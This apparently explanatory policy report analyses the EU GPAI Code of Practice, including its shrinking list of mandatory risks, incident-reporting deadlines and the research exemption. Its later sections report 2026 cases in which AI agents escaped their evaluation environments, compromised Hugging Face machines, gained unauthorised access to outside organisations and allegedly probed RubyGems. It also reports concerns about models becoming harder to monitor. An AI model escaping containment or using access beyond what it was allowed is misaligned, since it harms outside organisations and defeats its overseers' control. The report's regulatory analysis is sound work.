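The experts shortened the list of mandatory risks twice. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had six, and the second draft, which the Commission published in December 2024, had five. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

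| Version | Risks that every signatory had to include | Duty towards other risks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more, considering for example major accidents |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Signatories "commit to considering" a list that includes major accidents |
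| March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | A second list "for potential consideration" |
| July 2025 | The same four | Signatories "will draw upon" examples that include major accidents |

Major accidents were never on the mandatory list. The first draft had an open question about which risks the experts should add to the list next, but the later drafts only removed entries.

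The December draft came closest to a proper category for accidents. It grouped them under "infrastructure and system reliability", together with harm from malfunctions, interference with critical infrastructure, harm from a model's control of physical systems, and "single points of failures" when a whole system relies on a few models. The final text split up this group. It lists reliability and control of physical systems as sources of risk, and critical infrastructure as a separate example. It omits single points of failure, although the term describes the water agent's 400 utilities very well.

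The CBRN entries in the November and December 2024 drafts covered only weapons attacks. The final text is wider in this respect because it includes the words "or accidents".

### The dispute over the two lists

The December draft gives the considerations behind the experts' choice. Some came from the Act's definition, and others were practical: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether anyone had shown how to. Major accidents do poorly on the practical ones. Whether an agent poisons a town's water depends on the utility's alarms, staff and backup systems, which the model's provider may never see.

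In March 2025 the experts added that other parts of the Act and other laws would better address the risks on the second list. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, criticised this reasoning in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Its argument concerns fundamental rights, but much of it also applies to accidents. Most of the Act's other rules apply to AI systems, and a product can contain a dangerous model without being a high-risk system. Even the maker of a high-risk system must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information, and redesigning the system will probably not fix the model inside it.

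The experts' reason is stronger for accidents in one way, because industrial safety law, including the Seveso Directive, is older and more detailed than any law on bias in language models. It is weaker in another, because industrial safety law regulates the plant's operator, who usually cannot inspect or retrain the model. The Act's postponed rules for AI safety components also do not yet apply to the water agent.

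CDT also objected to the requirement that risks be specific to high-impact capabilities. A model is in the systemic-risk class only because it is already among the most advanced, so CDT thought a further test for each risk just gives providers a way to avoid addressing it. It wanted the Code to consider scale of impact as well, since the Act recognises that systemic risks grow with a model's reach. This would help with the water agent, whose danger comes largely from the number of utilities using it. But the words "specific to" are in Article 3(65), so the experts could not simply leave them out.

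A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), made the related complaint that the third draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The final wording partly addresses this complaint, because signatories must now draw on the examples, and any risk they keep needs acceptance criteria. However, the company still decides whether to keep a risk.

Some companies thought even the shorter mandatory list went too far. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, objected in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, to defining risks "outside of an established scientific consensus". This objection is weaker for accidents than for loss of control, because machines are known to fail and engineers have long measured how often.

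Hacker and colleagues describe the negotiations as a contest over whether systemic risk should focus on extreme dangers, the traditional subject of AI safety, or give equal weight to other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. They observe that the final list of four risks hardly mentions fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation. Major accidents did not clearly belong to either side. A contaminated water supply is not an existential threat, and few people would describe it primarily as a violation of rights. This may help explain why accidents stayed on the secondary list through successive versions without much argument about them.

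In its response to the third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Its director, Gaia Marcus, said that regulators set safety standards for engines instead of separately certifying every vehicle model that uses one. The comparison is a good argument for assessing accidents at the level of the model. But an engine test doesn't check a car's brakes, and a model assessment likewise doesn't check the safeguards in the systems built on the model.

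### What signatories and the Commission have published

The Code does not guarantee that the public will learn which risks a signatory has kept. Signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework, the document that describes how they manage systemic risks. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

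Existing documents show more about companies' procedures than about accidents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a University of Oxford report, compared company safety documents with the commitments in the Code's third draft. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures, which shows that the procedures were already familiar but not that anyone had applied them to accidents. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer, aimed at "potential catastrophic risks". Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work aligns with the Code. None of these documents establishes whether any signatory treats major accidents as a separate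 systemic risk.

Tools for collecting evidence focus on the four specified risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts results from 19 public benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into four groups, one for each risk. It has no group where a provider could find comparable evidence about accidents in water treatment or rail transport.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study dated 28 October, interprets another part of the chapter, Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The closest counterpart for risk identification seems to be a report from the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, which proposes that tests of a model's safety, as well as its capabilities, should trigger closer assessment. This would suit accidents better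 than capability tests alone, because an unreliable model could be flagged for assessment before it became more capable.

For now, companies largely decide for themselves whether to drop major accidents from their list of risks. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms still depend partly on the providers' own criteria. He proposes a public taxonomy that would make the providers' choices visible without dictating them. If such a taxonomy recorded the risks that each company had considered and rejected, outsiders could compare providers' reasons for dropping major accidents.

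## What happens when an accident occurs

If a model helps to cause an explosion or a blackout, its provider must determine whether the event is a "serious incident", which Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines by four kinds of harm. If it is, the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies. The Act has no duty that is triggered by a "major accident" as such. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines and lists what a report must contain, neither of which Article 55(1)(c) specifies.

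### Reports and deadlines

The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to look for accidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the companies that build on the model how to report an incident. These steps matter because a model's provider is rarely present at the plant or hospital where the harm occurs.

The initial report gives the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also explains what the signatory has done or plans to do, and what it recommends the authorities do. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns the signatory found while monitoring the model.

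The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm. Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, has nearly the same deadlines:

| Harm | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) | 5 days | No separate deadline |
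| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Suppose the water utility from the earlier example needs a week to trace an outbreak to its agent, and the software company needs another week to inform the model's provider. If nobody has died, the provider then has 15 days to report, so the AI Office might first hear of the outbreak 29 days after it began.

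Until an incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so the signatory has a good deal of influence over when the 60 days begin. It must keep its records for at least five years.

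The Code adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

The five-day deadline is hard to reconcile with the Act, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading, so the entry may set a faster deadline only for breaches that also cause one of those harms. But the entry refers to a model's involvement leading to a serious breach and does not mention any further harm, so signatories may have promised to report such breaches even when none of the four harms occurs. The choice between these two readings became important in the summer of 2026.

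### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It would be a near miss if the water agent cut the dose of disinfectant and an engineer noticed before the water left the plant. The signatory does not have to report a near miss separately, and no deadline applies.

A signatory must still use what it learns from near misses. They inform its list of possible systemic risks and can give it grounds to reassess its safety framework. They can also require it to update the Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. Near misses involving similar models count too, so a company may have to act on a competitor's near miss.

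The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss from an updated Model Report, which the company must provide within five business days of approving the update. However, the company must update the report only if the near miss seriously weakens its reasons for accepting a systemic risk. A company that dropped major accidents from its list has given no such reasons for them, so a near miss at a waterworks might not lead to an update.

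### How the Commission reads "serious" and "irreversible"

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed official interpretation of the definition. It covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the reports that providers of general-purpose models must submit under Article 55. But both reporting duties depend on the definition in Article 3(49), so the Commission would need a reason to interpret it differently for models.

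The European Commission had apparently not issued a final version of its guidance on serious AI incidents by 6 December 2026. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025, and the Commission's explanatory memorandum for the Digital Omnibus listed the guidance as still under preparation.

The draft's test for causation is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction, and an indirect link is enough. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the resulting harm. The draft excludes harm due to users' unexpected errors and counts only harm that arises from using a system for its intended purpose or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. This limit is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no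 single intended purpose.

The draft sets no numerical threshold for a "serious" disruption of critical infrastructure. Its examples are an imminent threat to life or physical safety, the destruction of key infrastructure, and disruption of social and economic activities. The last example could cover almost any large power cut.

"Irreversible" therefore does most of the work of excluding events. Signs of an irreversible disruption include:

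- damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, or that destroys specialised equipment with no ready replacement;
- contamination of water, soil or air;
- the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore;
- the permanent loss of a rail junction, substation or similar site that would take years to repair or replace;
- the loss of a satellite that would take years to replace.

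A four-hour grounding of flights meets none of these descriptions, even if it affects a whole country. They do cover contaminated drinking water, although a utility can often flush its pipes within days, so the Commission seems to use "irreversible" for some harm that is only difficult to undo. If a provider cannot tell after two days whether a disruption is irreversible, under the draft it should still file an initial report. This is sensible because engineers often learn only later whether they can save a damaged transformer.

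Under the draft, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations counts only if it significantly interferes with rights on a large scale. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

### The incidents of 2026

The first events to test these rules were failures to contain AI agents. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models left their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's internal controls. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI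 Office.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. Faisal reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and notified the three organisations four days later.

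Another case became public only because outsiders investigated it. In September, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and said it could not confirm the alleged attempt.

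According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv inferred that the company might be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. That is plausible, since the Hugging Face incident appeared to be the worst of its known incidents and was the one it reported.

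### Whether the companies had to report

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's decision to report does not show that it had to, because a cautious company may report an incident when it has no duty to.

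Lawyers can disagree about whether the Hugging Face case involved any of the four harms in Article 3(49). Nobody has reported a death or injury. The company would count as critical infrastructure only if its platform were necessary for an essential service, and the disruption would also have to be irreversible. If Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines, that might count as serious harm to property. Copying private code leaves the original usable, so copying fits the draft guidance's test for such harm poorly.

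A breach of fundamental-rights obligations is probably the best fit if the agents reached personal data protected by EU law, though the draft guidance would still require large-scale interference. If the agents reached only code, the strongest basis for a report may be the Code's cyberattack category, which has a five-day reporting deadline and applies to OpenAI because it signed the Code.

Anthropic's three cases involved unauthorised access, which alone is not one of the four harms. They could still meet the fundamental-rights or property conditions, depending on what the models read or damaged. The fundamental-rights condition also requires a connection with EU law, which may be missing if the organisations and their users are all outside the Union.

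By OpenAI's account, the RubyGems case involved no harm to report. The researchers allege only that the agents tried to exploit a flaw. If the agents tried and failed, the case is at most a near miss. A successful attack could have harmed property, or even critical infrastructure if altered software had reached a power company.

These cases expose a weakness in the reporting duty. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by the harm that results, not by the failure that led to it. Two agents could escape in the same way, one into a database of medical records and the other into an empty server, and only the first escape might be reportable, even though a regulator trying to prevent a major accident would want to know about both.

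### Whether the Act covers models under test

The companies may have a more basic defence in Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release, because these incidents happened during tests. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

Commission officials disagree, according to Faisal. They look at a test's effects, so in their view the exemption no longer applies once an escaped agent causes harm outside the laboratory, for instance to Hugging Face's users in the EU.

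The wording of the research exemption offers some support to both sides. Under Article 2(8), testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt, and an agent running code on another company's machines is certainly in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory. The Commission could argue more simply that breaking into another company's systems is not research, whatever the agent was doing beforehand.

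Whether the model has been released also matters. Faisal lists the models in Anthropic's cases as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. If the first two were already on the EU market, the exemption would not seem to cover tests of them, because it ends when a model is released. Anthropic could then have duties for some of the incidents but not for another that happened in much the same way.

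The Code suggests wider coverage, because signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" and the glossary counts a company's own use of its model as use. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that Article 2(8) excludes.

Which reading prevails matters far more for major accidents than for stolen code. On the lawyers' reading, Article 55 would not cover a model that escaped from a pre-release test and shut down a power grid, however many people it harmed. The Commission's reading would cover it, but coverage would depend on events the company did not plan, since a test would be exempt while the agent stayed contained and covered once it escaped. The precautions that might prevent an escape have to be taken before the test, so the duty to assess risk can only help prevent such an accident if it applies before anyone knows whether the agent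 will escape.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

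Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. Constantin reports that in October she told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

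The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. According to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Faisal dates the requests to 14 October, the day Virkkunen discussed enforcement in Dublin, but dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had already reported them on 9 October.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked in November how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It asked too about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to check companies' claims itself, because the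 most demanding duties depend on what providers declare.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc writes that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

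Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on that basis would concern what the companies should have foreseen, so the Commission could bring it without proving that any incident met the definition in Article 3(49). The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption. It has not publicly classified any of these incidents as a major accident, and the Act gives it no procedure for doing so.
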